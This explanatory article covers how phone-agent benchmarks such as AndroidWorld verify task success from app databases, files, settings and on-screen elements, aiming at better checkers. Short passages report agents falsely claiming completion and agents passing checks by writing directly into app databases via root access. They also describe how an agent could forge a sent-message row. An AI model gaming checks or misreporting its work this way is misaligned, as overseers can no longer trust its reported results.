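# Checking task success in phone-agent benchmarks from app data and the accessibility tree

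## What a success check does and where it can look

A phone agent is a program that operates a smartphone's apps in place of a person. It receives an instruction in ordinary language, then repeatedly reads the screen and taps, swipes or types until it reports that it has finished or runs out of permitted steps. In current agents, a multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, makes most of the decisions. Most agents run on a separate computer that controls the phone, though *Coati* (Ying, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes one that users install on the phone as an app.

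A benchmark needs a way to decide whether an agent completed each task. The program that does this is the checker, which papers also call a verifier, validator, evaluator or success detector. It can wrongly report success (a false pass), which raises the agent's score, or wrongly report failure (a false fail), which lowers it. Developers also train agents on verdicts like these, so both kinds of error can affect how agents behave.

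The agent's own report is a poor substitute for a checker. Ying and colleagues gave their agent an internal audit that rejects doubtful claims of completion. Over three trials, 299 completions passed the audit, but the benchmark counted 16 of them as failures. For FinalRun, another agent in the same comparison, 14.5% of declared completions were false.

### One attempt, from reset to verdict

AndroidWorld (Rawles, Clinckemaillie and colleagues, 2024) is the standard benchmark for phone agents. It has 116 task templates across 20 apps. The calendar app has the most, with 17, followed by Android's Settings app with 15, the note-taking app Markor with 14 and a recipe app with 13. The apps run on an emulator, a software copy of an Android phone that a researcher can reset to a known state. The benchmark controls the emulator through the Android Debug Bridge (adb), a command-line tool that lets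 a computer read and operate a connected phone or emulator.

For a task that involves sending a text message, the benchmark first generates parameters by drawing a phone number and a message at random, then writes them into a template to give the agent a concrete instruction. During initialisation, it empties the phone's database of text messages and sets the clock to 15:34 UTC on 15 October 2023, a date it uses for every task so that "tomorrow" always means the same day. When the agent stops, the success function checks whether the database contains a message with the right number and text. A tear-down routine then clears the database so that nothing carries over into the next task.

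The random parameters make memorised solutions much less useful. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026), in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, wrote a script that replays a recorded sequence of successful actions without reading the screen. On MobileWorld, a phone benchmark in which each task always begins from the same state, the script succeeded on 41.5% of tasks, compared with 32.7% for the model whose actions it copied. On the researchers' own benchmark, which varies the data, the visual theme and the opening screen, the script succeeded on 6.9% of tasks and the model on 45.7%.

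When task parameters vary, the checking code must give the right answer for every draw, and some draws are harder than others. In Rawles and colleagues' tests, one agent scored 27.6%, 26.3% and 33.2% on three random seeds (the numbers that fix which parameters come up). Later evaluations often keep the seed of 30 used for AndroidWorld's main results. *Latent World Action Model for GUI Agents* (2026) uses it with one draw per template, so that every method it compares faces identical goals.

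When AndroidWorld first appeared, the best agent completed 30.6% of its tasks. The human score was 80.0%, set by two software engineers who had a single try at each task and failed some through slips such as a wrong file extension. Ying and colleagues report a higher score than either for Coati, 86.5% averaged over three trials, with every task held to AndroidWorld's official step budget of about ten steps for a simple task.

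A success rate should be reported with the step limit used to measure it. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) scored the same runs of one agent in two ways. Under the official limits, a median of 12 actions per task, its success rate was 81.0%. With up to 100 actions and half an hour per task, and a checker that Zhang had corrected, it was 96.3%. Another agent in that study scored 91.4% under the looser rules and 62.9% under the official ones. An AndroidWorld score above 90% reported without its step limit may therefore depend heavily on extra steps.

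### Why apps give no verdict of their own

A program can read the score in a video game, but a messaging app keeps no comparable measure of success. It will send any text to any number, and it has no record of what the user wanted to do, such as tell Jane about Thursday. *AndroidEnv* (Toyama, Hamel and colleagues, 2021) notes that Android itself has "no inherent rewards or episodes", so benchmark builders must define where each task begins and ends and how to judge whether it went well.

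One early method was to compare the agent's actions with a person's. Someone performs the task once while researchers record each action, and the evaluation then checks at every step whether the agent chose the same action. This needs no live phone and is easy to run on thousands of examples, but it can count correct actions as errors. If the person opened the calendar from its icon and the agent found it through search, the agent's first action is marked wrong even though both routes end in the same calendar entry. Rawles and colleagues add that apps do not always behave identically from one run to the next, and that an agent may take a wrong turn, notice, and recover. A step-by-step comparison penalises the wrong turn without crediting the recovery.

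Toyama and colleagues at DeepMind built AndroidEnv for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, so the platform needed a reward signal from a live device. A task definition could take that signal from log messages that an app writes while it runs, or from Android's accessibility service, the part of the system that supports screen readers. The first release had over 100 tasks in roughly 30 apps. Many were games, but one involved setting a timer.

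Checking success from log messages was difficult because ordinary apps do not log when a user has achieved a particular goal. As Rawles and colleagues explain, somebody has to modify the app's source code to add logging statements for each task. That is reasonable work for a game with an obvious winning condition, but impossible for an app whose source code is unavailable. AndroidWorld still uses AndroidEnv to communicate with the emulator, but it does not modify the apps and instead inspects what they write to storage or display on the screen.

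### Where the evidence lies

An Android device offers a checker five main places to look.

| Place | What it holds | An AndroidWorld task that relies on it |
|---|---|---|
| An app's private directory | Databases, preference files (small files of named settings) and other internal data | Send a text message |
| Shared storage | Photos, recordings, downloads, documents | Save a drawing in the Pictures folder |
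| System settings | Device-wide switches and values, such as Wi-Fi and brightness | Turn Wi-Fi off |
| The accessibility tree | A structured list of the elements on screen, with their text, type, position and flags such as "checked" | Create a timer without starting it |
| Pixels | The image on the display | None |

The first three rows are stored state, which is anything an app or Android has written to storage. AndroidWorld relies heavily on it. Of the 116 tasks in the list that Rawles and colleagues published, 50 are checked with database queries alone, 24 with files, 14 with Android's system interfaces, 7 with on-screen elements, and one with both a file and a database query. The other 20 are labelled "string match". Most of those are questions that the agent must answer in words, but a few look mislabelled. For example, making a playlist in the video player VLC has this label, but the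 paper's sample code for the task queries a database.

D'Oro and colleagues call this approach "privileged verification" and make it the first of their five principles for benchmark design. The checker needs elevated privileges because Android gives each app its own user identity and directory, and file permissions keep other apps out. Text messages, for example, are in a database under `/data/data/com.android.providers.telephony/`. On a retail phone, adb has limited rights, so these permissions block it too. Emulator images for developers can grant adb root (administrator) access, which overrides the permissions and lets the checker open any app's files.

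A check that works on an emulator may not be possible on someone's own phone. Root access can also let an agent bypass the app. Ying and colleagues found that several successes reported for competing agents came from driving apps through adb and writing directly into their private databases, and they did not count these successes in their own comparison. A checker that only tests whether the right row exists cannot distinguish a row that the app saved from one that the agent inserted directly.

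Even with root access, a check can read only what is stored on the phone. If an app keeps its records on a company's server, the phone may hold only a partial copy or none. AndroidWorld avoids this problem by using apps that need no login and keep their data locally. That is a sensible choice for a benchmark, but it leaves out much of what people do on their phones.

A check can also read the right data and still give the wrong verdict. Zhang found five AndroidWorld task templates in which the official check rejects valid results, although *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026), a survey, describes the benchmark's rewards as "zero-noise" because they come from system internals. In two of the five, the agent must turn the brightness to its maximum. The check requires a stored value of 255, but the Settings app displays 100% for anything from 249 upwards. The check therefore reads a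 value between 249 and 254 correctly but wrongly fails the task because its rule is too strict.

The screen also shows only a little at once. Lim, Jang and colleagues (2026) note in *AndroidFlux* that a screenshot alone does not reveal an app's databases, the phone's files or the stack of other screens open behind the current one. In one of Ying and colleagues' runs, the agent had to hide every listing marked "Sold" in a test app. It hid one of six and claimed completion. The other five were further down the list, out of view, and an audit of the final screen accepted the claim. In another run, on a repetitive task, the agent changed the app's data correctly, but the audit rejected the result three times because no single screen could show all six items. These were the agent's internal audits, not benchmark verdicts, but a benchmark checker that saw only the last screen could wrongly pass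 or fail a run in the same ways.

### One timer, five places to look

AndroidWorld's timer task asks the agent to set a timer for a randomly drawn length of time, such as 16 minutes and 35 seconds, without starting it.

The Clock app's private directory seems the natural first place to look, since a record there could show that a timer of that length exists and perhaps whether it is running. But the app may keep digits that a user has typed and not yet confirmed only in working memory, in which case the directory holds nothing new even if the agent did everything right. Shared storage and the system settings don't help, because a countdown in the Clock app wouldn't normally leave a trace in either, so finding nothing there is not evidence of failure.

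When inspecting stored state is impractical, AndroidWorld checks on-screen elements instead. For the timer task, it compares the time on display with the time in the instruction. The accessibility tree supplies the digits as text, so the comparison can be exact. The check also catches a timer that is still running, because within a second or so the display no longer reads 16:35. But if an agent set the timer properly and then returned to the home screen, the checker would have nothing to compare. The pixels contain the same digits as an image, so another program would have to read them and could make mistakes.

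All five places describe the phone when the checker runs, but the instruction not to start the timer may concern something earlier. The AI developer H Company has published a trace, titled *Android World Task*, of an agent attempting this task with the same numbers. The agent opens the Clock app, goes to the timer tab and types the digits. It next writes the note "Pause the running timer", then resets the countdown to 16:35, leaves it paused and finishes.

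According to the agent, the timer ran for a while. A checker that tested only for the requested digits at the end would find them whether or not the agent had pressed start. To tell the two runs apart, it would need evidence from during the attempt, such as the sequence of screens or a log of the agent's actions. Someone would first have to decide whether the difference matters. Taken literally, the instruction forbids starting the timer at any point, so a verdict of success would be a false pass, but a user who only wanted a timer ready for later would have no complaint.

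## Defining success and setting the starting state

A checker needs a condition that a program can evaluate as true or false. An instruction such as "add a budget meeting to my calendar" does not specify one, so the task's author has to decide which facts about the phone would count as success.

One AndroidWorld template is for creating an event in Simple Calendar Pro with a given date, hour, title, description and length in minutes. Rawles and colleagues reduce this to a single test, `event_exists(event)`, which is true if the calendar contains an event with those values. The template does not mention a colour or a reminder, so a checker that required particular ones would produce false fails. Whoever writes the checker must also decide what to do where the wording is unclear, such as whether a title in the wrong letter case counts. The two engineers who set AndroidWorld's human score lost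 some marks by misinterpreting instructions. Better wording can remove some of the doubt. For example, the template for finding which events fall on a given date includes an instruction to answer with the titles only, separated by commas.

The success condition describes the phone's state when the agent stops. The right event must be absent from the calendar at the start for its presence at the end to be evidence that the agent created it.

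### Preparing the phone

D'Oro and colleagues require every starting state to be feasible (the agent can complete the task), coherent (the data added for the task fits what is already on the phone) and non-trivial (the task is not already done).

Leftover data is the simplest problem. In the text-message task, a matching message from an earlier run would satisfy the check before the agent did anything. AndroidWorld clears the message database before and after each attempt. Clearing it before prevents this problem even if the earlier run crashed before its tear-down, and clearing it after protects later tasks that read messages without clearing them first.

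Tasks that edit, delete or look something up need existing data, so the set-up code also adds, or seeds, items. Targets are the items the instruction concerns. Distractors, which AndroidWorld calls "noise", are similar items the agent should leave alone. For a task that builds a playlist in VLC, AndroidWorld creates the video files that belong in the playlist and others that do not. To pass the check, the playlist must contain only the requested files, in the requested order, so an agent that adds every file fails.

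Seeding can also make a task impossible, such as sending $200 from a wallet that holds $50. DigiWorld, the benchmark that D'Oro and colleagues built from 15 purpose-made apps, has about ten sets of data for each app, and its software tests every task against every set in advance. For example, it checks that a wallet holds enough for a transfer and, if an app limits the number of saved addresses, that the list is not already full. When the set-up code inserts records for a task, it fills in details from the existing database, so a task about a room in a smart home refers to a room that exists.

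AndroidWorld's fixed clock also keeps the seeded data consistent with the task wording. One template tells the agent to delete all events scheduled for "this" followed by a weekday. The set-up code must convert that weekday to a date before it can place the target events, and the date is right only if the phone is set to the same day that the code assumes. Starting at 15:34 UTC leaves more than eight hours before the date changes, far longer than an attempt should take.

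A random seed fixes the parameters. The same draw of parameters has to supply the instruction, the starting data and the expected result, or the three won't match. The draw also affects difficulty. In AndroidWorld's expense task, the agent that Rawles and colleagues tested could choose the category "Housing", which was visible on the screen. It consistently failed when the task required "Food", which it could reach only by scrolling sideways.

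Even careful set-up can produce a task that is already complete, for instance when a random record matches the target. D'Oro and colleagues catch these cases by running the full success check on each starting state before any agent acts and discarding every state that passes. They rate AndroidWorld as only partly protected, because it prepares each task but does not systematically verify the states its random draws produce. There are too many possible draws to check in advance, but a benchmark could run the success check after each set-up and draw again if the state already passes.

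### Deletion, where absence counts as success

The starting state matters most when success means that something is absent. One AndroidWorld task requires the agent to delete a named file, and the published pseudocode for its check is `!file_exists(file_name)`, which is true when no file of that name exists. Whether three simple agents pass depends on what the folder held at the start and on whether the check examines anything besides the target file.

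| Folder at the start | Condition | Agent does nothing | Agent deletes everything | Agent deletes the target only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty, because set-up failed | Target is absent | False pass | False pass | Impossible |
| Target only | Target is absent | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Target and distractors | Target is absent | Fail | False pass | Pass |
| Target and distractors | Target is absent and distractors remain | Fail | Fail | Pass |

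If a task is to delete a file, that file must be on the phone at the start, or an agent that does nothing will pass. The phone also needs distractors, which are other files the agent should leave alone. Without them, an agent that deletes everything ends in the same state as one that deletes only the target. The check must also confirm that the distractors are still there, or the agent that deletes everything will still pass.

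*Beyond the GUI Paradigm* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that has good distractors but doesn't check whether the agent leaves them alone. The agent must delete every expense below one dollar from an expense app. The set-up code adds about 20 expenses between $1 and $100 as distractors, plus three to five below a dollar so that an agent that does nothing always fails. The check passes the agent if no expenses below a dollar remain, so an agent that emptied the whole table would also pass. Comparing the table row by row before and after the attempt would catch this error.

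### Questions that leave no trace

In some tasks, including 150 of DigiWorld's 387 scenarios, the agent has to find information. A correct attempt changes nothing on the phone that the checker could look for, so the checker has to compare the agent's reply with an expected answer. The benchmark can compute that answer because it created the data.

One AndroidWorld task is to report how many activities of a given category the user did this week in OpenTracks, an app that records sports. Suppose the category is running. The set-up code adds three runs from this week, which makes the expected answer 3, and then adds random activities as distractors. If one of those is also a run from this week, the true answer becomes 4 but the expected answer stays 3, so an agent that counts correctly fails and one that misses a run passes.

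AndroidWorld prevents this with exclusion conditions, which random data must not meet. For a question about the events on a certain date, no distractor may start on that date. For the running question, no distractor may be both a run and from this week. Excluding all other runs would also keep the answer correct, but it would make the task easier, because an agent that ignored the dates would still count three. The best distractors are runs from earlier weeks and workouts in other sports from this week.

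"This week" causes another problem because weeks can start on Monday or Sunday. The fixed date, 15 October 2023, was a Sunday, so it was the last day of the week under the first convention and the first day under the second. Runs on the 11th, 13th and 15th therefore give an answer of 3 if weeks start on Monday and 1 if they start on Sunday. The task's author has to state the convention in the instruction or follow the one the app displays.

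Writing such tasks is partly mechanical. AndroidWorld stores each question as structured data, with the prompt, the items to seed, the exclusion conditions and one of a few functions that return the answer as a count, a sum or the values themselves. Rawles and colleagues had a language model draft new questions in this format. The drafts often had missing or invented fields, or prompts that were too vague, so a person had to review each one. They still found that editing a draft could be quicker than writing a question from scratch.

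The checker must then recognise a correct answer. For the activity count, AndroidWorld's pseudocode converts the reply to an integer, so "3" passes but "You went running three times" fails. This strictness is fair because the prompt asks for a single integer. A small number is easy to guess, but running the task with several random seeds reduces the effect of luck.

Gu and colleagues use a looser rule for lists. Their checker passes any reply that contains every expected item with the same spelling and capitalization. One of their questions asks which expenses are above the user's average, and an agent could pass it by listing every expense in the app, just as an agent could pass the deletion task by deleting every expense.

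In *MobileGym* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a simulated phone that runs in a web browser, the agent finishes each question task by entering its answer in a form instead of replying in free text. Each field has a type, such as a number or a choice from a list, and a matching rule for that type. This removes two errors that Wu, Hao and colleagues describe in text matching: rejecting a correct answer in different words, and accepting a reply whose reasoning happens to mention the right value. The form adds work for the agent, so these tasks get 15 extra steps. DigiWorld keeps free-form replies and uses matching rules that recognise different ways of writing numbers, dates and durations.

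### Half marks

Some instructions contain two requests. One AndroidWorld template asks the agent to turn on Wi-Fi and open a named app, and the score is the average of two checks:

`(wifi_enabled() + app_launched(app_name)) / 2.0`

Each check returns 1 or 0. An agent that opens the app but leaves Wi-Fi off scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, and so does one that turns Wi-Fi on but never opens the app. But if Wi-Fi is already on when the attempt begins, an agent that does nothing scores 0.5, and one that only opens the app scores 1.

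Partial credit separates an agent that nearly finished from one that never started. This is particularly helpful in training, where a weak agent may almost never complete a task and would otherwise get no signal about which attempts were better. But an average score over many tasks doesn't show how many were completed. Ten attempts that each score 0.5 have the same mean as five complete successes and five complete failures, although none of the ten completed its task.

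Wu and colleagues report task completion and subtask completion separately. On their 256 test tasks, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 58.8% of the tasks and passed 72.1% of the subtasks. The weakest model, Qwen3-VL-4B-Instruct, completed 9.4% and passed 20.1%, so scoring it by subtasks would have more than doubled its score.

### What else changed on the phone

A check on the final state covers only what its author thought to include. If an agent sends a message meant for Jane to a stranger, notices the mistake and then sends it to Jane, the check passes because the right message is in the database, even though the stranger also received it.

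MobileGym can detect such side effects because it stores all the data from its 28 simulated apps in one structured record. Wu and colleagues compare that record before and after each attempt and flag any change the task did not call for. Across nine agents, the share of attempts with at least one unexpected change ranged from 4.7% for Doubao-Seed-2.0-Pro, which completed 52.0% of tasks, to 14.5% for Qwen3.6-Plus, which completed 45.7%. However, more successful agents did not always cause fewer side effects.

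A full comparison is harder on a real Android system because apps update caches, timestamps and logs on their own. A checker that flagged every difference would flag almost every run. The checker's author therefore has to choose which data to compare, and the checker will miss changes anywhere else. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) argues that nobody can list in advance all the ways a task can go wrong. Its method adds a separate review of the agent's recorded actions for anything the user did not request, such as an extra item in a shopping cart. If the review finds something, the outcome almost always becomes a failure.

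Failed attempts can also do damage, but pass/fail scoring gives the same score to an agent that left the phone untouched and one that deleted half the contacts. *LegacyWorld* (2026), a benchmark for older desktop software, grew out of discussions with specialists in healthcare and administration, who pointed out that a failed run may leave lasting changes in files and records. It therefore sorts attempts into four outcomes instead of two.

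### When the route matters

The final state also gives little information about how the agent reached it. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) criticizes AndroidWorld and similar benchmarks because their scores show whether an agent completed a task but not how reliably it did so. An agent that goes through six wrong screens can score the same as one that goes straight to the right button.

In June 2026, Gu and colleagues tested whether three coding agents, programs that normally write and run software, could operate a phone without using its screen. The agents could send text commands through adb to query databases, read and write files and control Android's services. They received no screenshots or accessibility trees, and their instructions banned taps and swipes. If an agent wrote directly into an app's data, it was supposed to stop the app afterwards so that the app would load the new data.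 The study used the benchmarks' own checkers on all 116 AndroidWorld tasks and on 117 MobileWorld tasks, with three random seeds. It left out the AndroidLab benchmark because its checks depend on what the interface is showing.

| Agent | Works through | AndroidWorld | MobileWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 | Commands | 71.8% | 51.9% |
| mini-swe-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Commands | 70.7% | 43.6% |
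| Terminus-2 with GPT-5.3 Codex | Commands | 63.2% | 36.2% |
| Terminus-2 with MiniMax M2.7 | Commands | 55.2% | 16.8% |
| GUI-Owl-1.5-32B | Screen | 69.3% | 43.2% |
| MAI-UI-8B | Screen | 68.1% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Screen | 57.8% | 13.3% |

The best command-line agent beat all three screen-based agents on both benchmarks, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the interface. That agent used Claude Opus 4.7, a frontier model, while the screen-based agents used much smaller open models. On the public MobileWorld leaderboard, which Gu and colleagues also reproduce, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56.4% using the screen, higher than its 51.9% with commands, though the surrounding software was different.

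The command-line agents had a much larger lead on 45 new tasks, such as listing the apps with permission to use the phone's location. They scored 60.7% to 68.9%, while the screen-based agents scored 22.2% to 33.3%. A language model generated the tasks, and three phone users vetted them. The researchers chose tasks poorly suited to touchscreens, so this gap does not apply to phone use in general.

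The reference solutions are the more important result for people who build checkers. For each task, Gu and colleagues looked for a sequence of commands that would pass the official check without using the screen. A coding agent proposed solutions after studying earlier attempts, with up to five tries per task and comments from a human reviewer. Solutions could not read the checker's code or contain a ready-made answer. Three outside professionals then reviewed each solution independently, and a single rejection excluded the task. The final set has solutions for 103 of the 116 AndroidWorld tasks and 101 of the 117 MobileWorld tasks.

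Most of the 13 remaining AndroidWorld tasks involve taking photos, recording sound, drawing, or reading text from images and video. The timer task is also among them, because the researchers found no command that sets a timer without starting it. In MobileWorld, the reviewers excluded some tasks even though the check would have accepted a solution. One asks the agent to set a picture of a tiger as its profile header on the social network Mastodon, and an agent could choose the right file by its name, `tiger.jpg`, without looking at the picture. The figure of 101 therefore understates how many MobileWorld checks an agent could pass without seeing anything.

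We therefore also need to know which actions an agent could take before concluding from these checks that it can use a touchscreen. Ying and colleagues refused to count successes that came from writing into apps' databases because they were comparing agents meant to use the apps. Gu and colleagues allowed such writes because they wanted to test commands. Both choices are reasonable, but scores obtained under the two rules should not be compared with each other.

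Many users don't care how the agent completes a task. A calendar event is a stored record, so if the app loads it properly, it will produce the same reminder whether the agent entered it through the app's interface or inserted it with a command. A sent text message is different, because the database row only records the sending. An agent could insert a row marked "sent" without sending anything, and a check that reads only the database would pass it.

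The instruction may also specify how to do the task. AndroidWorld's text-message template specifies Simple SMS Messenger, but the check reads Android's shared message database, so a message sent with another app would also pass. The benchmark's author has to decide whether that is a false pass, which depends on whether the user cared about the app or only about the message.

Some actions need the user's permission. *PhoneHarness* (2026), which tests agents that mix screen actions with commands, labels tasks as safe to complete, requiring confirmation, or never to be done automatically. Its checkers examine the record of the agent's actions as well as the state of the phone, because a payment the user approved and one the agent made without asking can leave the same balance.

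## Checking database records and saved files

An author needs to know how an app stores events before turning a condition such as `event_exists(event)` into code. Many Android apps use SQLite, a small database engine that runs inside the app and keeps each database in an ordinary file. Each table in a database holds one kind of item, with one row per item and a fixed set of columns. In Android's shared calendar database, each row of the events table is one event, with columns for its title, location, start and end. Reminders and attendees are in separate tables, according to Android Developers' *Calendar provider overview*, so a check that read only the events table could not determine whether the agent had set a reminder.

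### Finding the rows that change

Every app has a package name, such as `com.example.calendar`. According to Android Developers' *sqlite3*, an app's databases are in `/data/data/<package name>/databases/`. With root access, the author can open a command line on the phone through adb and list that directory.

If the directory is empty, the app may not have created its database yet, so it is worth opening the app once and checking again. Finished benchmarks can have this problem too. In an entry in Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / google-research/android_world issues and pull requests*, an AndroidWorld user reported that the VLC database did not exist when the benchmark tried to set up the playlist task. Midscene, which tested its own agent on AndroidWorld, changed all nine expense tasks to wait for the app to create its tables before adding test data.

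The directory may also hold several databases. Packt's *SMS/MMS analysis*, a guide from the Android 5 era, lists both `mmssms.db` and `telephony.db` for text messages, and the messages are in `mmssms.db`. Files with a database's name plus `-wal`, `-shm` or `-journal` belong to that database and are not separate databases.

The `sqlite3` command-line tool can then open the likeliest file. Its `.schema` command prints the table's definition, including the names of the columns, and `.dump` prints the contents:

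```
sqlite3 /data/data/com.example.calendar/databases/events.db
.schema events
.dump events
```

Column names rarely explain the values. A column might use 0 for an event that never repeats, or store a time in seconds where another app uses milliseconds. To find out reliably what the values mean, the author dumps the table, creates an event by hand in the app, dumps the table again and compares the two versions. Repeating this with one detail changed, such as a weekly event instead of a single one, shows which column holds that detail.

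Deleting an event by hand also helps, because some apps keep the row and set a "deleted" flag. A check that required the row to be absent would then mark every correct deletion as a failure. Two dumps taken a few minutes apart, with nobody touching the phone, show which columns the app updates by itself. The comparison should ignore those columns.

Benchmark developers have to repeat all of this for each app. *Same Tasks, Different Apps* (2026) presents AnyAppBench, which tests whether an agent that can complete a task in one app can also complete it in another. The success condition stays the same, but each supported pair of task and app has its own verifier, because two calendar apps can store the same event differently. The benchmark added 41 apps, and each needed its own code for setting up and checking tasks. Later versions of an app can also change its tables, so a working check may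 need to be updated.

### A one-hour meeting in numbers

Suppose the instruction is to create a one-hour event called "Budget meeting" on 20 October 2023 at 14:00, and the phone's time zone is UTC. Suppose also that the app stores times as Unix timestamps, which count the seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC. A correct attempt should produce this row:

| Title | Start | End | Seconds between repeats |
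|---|---|---|---|
| Budget meeting | 1697810400 | 1697814000 | 0 |

The end is 3,600 seconds after the start, which is one hour. If the calendar held 20 events before the attempt, it should afterwards hold the same 20 and one new row with these values. In outline, the comparison is:

```
kept    = every row in before is also in after
added   = rows in after that are not in before
success = kept and len(added) == 1 and added[0] matches expected
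```

Shorter checks, such as counting the rows or searching for a matching one, miss some errors.

| What the agent did | Rows after | Check for 21 rows | Check that a match exists | Check for the same 20 plus one match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added the correct event | 21 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Added the correct event twice | 22 | Fail | False pass | Fail |
| Overwrote an old event with the new details | 20 | Fail | False pass | Fail |
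| Added the correct event and renamed an old one | 21 | False pass | False pass | Fail |
| Added the event on the wrong day | 21 | False pass | Fail | Fail |

*LegacyWorld* uses the same approach for desktop software that stores patient records. Its checkers take a snapshot of the database before and after each attempt and accept only the intended changes to rows or fields. For an editing task, one existing row should differ, and only in the field the user asked to change.

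Time zones are a common source of error. On 20 October 2023, London was an hour ahead of UTC. If the phone were set to London time, an agent that correctly entered 14:00 would produce a start time of 1697806800, which is 13:00 UTC. A checker that used UTC would expect 1697810400 and wrongly fail the agent. It would also wrongly pass an agent that entered 15:00, because 15:00 in London was 14:00 UTC. Checking the duration would not reveal the problem, since the event lasts 3,600 seconds either way.

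The time-zone error does not appear on some dates. British clocks went back to UTC on 29 October 2023. AndroidWorld's clock always starts on 15 October, so a template that asks for an event "in two weeks from today" puts it on the day of the change. An author who tested a phone set to London time with an afternoon event from that template would see correct verdicts and might conclude that the check worked. The safest method is to set the phone's time zone during set-up. Otherwise the checker has to read the zone from the phone and apply the offset for the event's date, which may differ from today's.

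The comparison also covers only the columns its author lists. If the agent accidentally makes the budget meeting repeat every Friday, the new row has the right title, start and end, but the repeat interval is 604,800 seconds instead of 0. A check that left out this column would still pass the attempt.

A check can make the opposite error when the user wants a repeating event. In another AndroidWorld run published by H Company, the agent has to create a 60-minute review session that recurs weekly, forever. If the check ignored repetition, a single session on the first date would pass. To verify "forever", the check may need to read a further column, because an app can store an end date for the series.

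The list of columns should therefore cover everything the instruction states and anything else for which only one value makes sense. For example, someone who asks for a meeting on 20 October expects it not to recur, even if they don't say so.

### What a text-message row proves

AndroidWorld's text-message task, SendSms, needs a simpler check because the message database starts empty. In the pseudocode that Rawles and colleagues published, the agent passes if the database contains a row with the right number and text. An app may add a country code, spaces or brackets to the phone number the agent typed, so converting the stored and expected numbers to one format before comparing them avoids a false fail.

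Android Developers describes separate categories for drafts, pending outgoing messages, sent messages and the inbox, so a matching message row proves different things depending on its category.

| Category of the matching row | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Draft | The messaging app saved the text | Whether anybody tried to send it |
| Pending outgoing | The message is waiting to go out | Whether sending will succeed |
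| Sent | The phone recorded the message as sent | Whether it reached the other person |

The checker should accept only rows in the sent category. If it searched every category, it would pass an agent that wrote the message but never pressed send. Since the database started empty, the checker could also require exactly one sent message, which would fail an agent that texted a stranger before texting Jane.

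Confirming that a message was delivered would take evidence beyond the phone's own record of sending, such as a delivery report from the network or a check of the recipient's phone. AndroidWorld has neither, because it picks a random number with nobody at the other end. Checking the phone's record is acceptable for testing whether an agent can operate a messaging app, but a pass only shows that the phone recorded the message as sent.

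A text message may also get stuck while sending. According to Ecosyste.ms, one change to AndroidWorld made the text-message validator check for a stuck sending screen, in case the emulator fails for an unknown reason. Without such a check, the benchmark could count an emulator fault as a failure by the agent.

Android generally records messages in this database whichever app sends them, although Packt notes that other apps may keep their own copies. If a task names Simple SMS Messenger, a checker can still test whether the agent used that app by reading the creator column. According to Android Developers' *Sent*, this column usually contains the package name of the app that sent the message. Android fills it in and apps cannot change it, but an agent with root access could forge the value by writing to the database file directly.

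### Changes waiting in the write-ahead log

Depending on how the database records changes, SQLite may save a row in a separate file. A checker can then miss the row even if it looks for the right one in the right database.

By default, SQLite uses a rollback journal. It copies the original data to a separate file, so it can restore the data if something goes wrong, and then writes the change into the main database file. With a write-ahead log, SQLite leaves the main file unchanged and adds the change to a second file, usually named after the database with `-wal` at the end. It later transfers the changes to the main file in a step called a checkpoint. By default, a checkpoint occurs when the log reaches about 1,000 pages (the blocks that make up a SQLite database), or roughly 4 MB, and when the last connection to the database closes.

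A single calendar event changes very few pages, so it can stay in the log for as long as the app keeps the database open. For the budget meeting, the sequence could be:

1. Before the attempt, `events.db` contains 20 events and `events.db-wal` is empty.
2. The agent taps "Save". SQLite adds the changed pages to the log, followed by a record that commits the change. The event is now saved, although `events.db` has not changed.
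3. The checker copies only `events.db`, finds 20 events and reports a false fail.
4. Later, a checkpoint moves the new event into `events.db`. The same checker would now find 21 events and report a pass.

The verdict depends on when the checkpoint happened, which has nothing to do with the agent. The fault is hard to trace because someone who opens the database an hour later may find the event in the main file.

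Reading the main database file without its log can also miss deletions. *Retention Horizons of Volatile Stores in iOS and Android Extractions* (2026) compared databases with and without their logs on 25 iOS devices, which also use SQLite. On 18 of them, the main file of one system database still contained old rows that the log had deleted. The oldest record in that file was up to 112 days older than the oldest one left after the log was applied. In another system database, applying the log never changed the oldest record. In a phone benchmark, a checker that reads an outdated main file could fail an agent that made the correct deletion, or pass one that wrongly deleted a distractor row.

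Write-ahead logs are common on Android. Since Android 9, the default has been what AOSP's *Compatibility write-ahead logging for apps* calls compatibility mode, in which a database has a write-ahead log but only one connection at a time. An app can choose its own setting, and a device maker can switch the mode off. Apps that use Room, an Android database library, get full write-ahead logging by default, except on devices classed as low-memory. Since AndroidWorld's emulator runs Android 13, whoever writes a checker should assume the app uses a log unless they have confirmed that it doesn't.

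#### Reading the complete database

The simplest solution is to run the query on the phone:

```
adb shell "sqlite3 /data/data/com.example.calendar/databases/events.db 'SELECT * FROM events;'"
```

SQLite then combines the files itself, taking the latest committed version of each page it needs from the log, or from the main file if the log has none. Searching the log for the event's title with an ordinary text tool is unreliable because the log can contain changes that the app never committed. SQLite also reuses the log by overwriting it from the beginning, so old data may remain further on.

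The official Android Developers instructions for copying a database to a computer use `adb pull` on a single file, which is enough only if the write-ahead log holds no changes missing from that file. The checker therefore also has to copy any `-wal` file and keep it beside the main file under its original name. According to SQLite's documentation, separating the two can lose committed changes or corrupt the database.

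The copies of the database file and its write-ahead log also have to reflect the same state of the database. Suppose the checker copies `events.db`, a checkpoint then moves the new event from the log into that file, and SQLite starts overwriting the log before the checker copies it. The new event may be in neither copy. Stopping the app first prevents this, but a forced stop may leave the log in place, so the checker still needs both files. A forced stop also clears the app from the screen and discards anything it held only in memory, so a check that needs the screen as well should read it before stopping the app.

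Opening the copied database in DB Browser for SQLite, a desktop program, and closing it cleanly leaves a single file and no log, according to CommonsWare's *DB Browser for SQLite*. That file is convenient to keep as evidence for later review.

Benchmarks that run several emulators at once should give each its own folder for copied files. AndroidWorld had to fix a race condition in which parallel emulators interfered with each other's file copying during set-up. Set-up code that replaces a database must also handle its write-ahead log. Gu and colleagues instructed their command-line agents to remove any corrupt database they found, along with its `-wal` and `-shm` files, before creating a new one.

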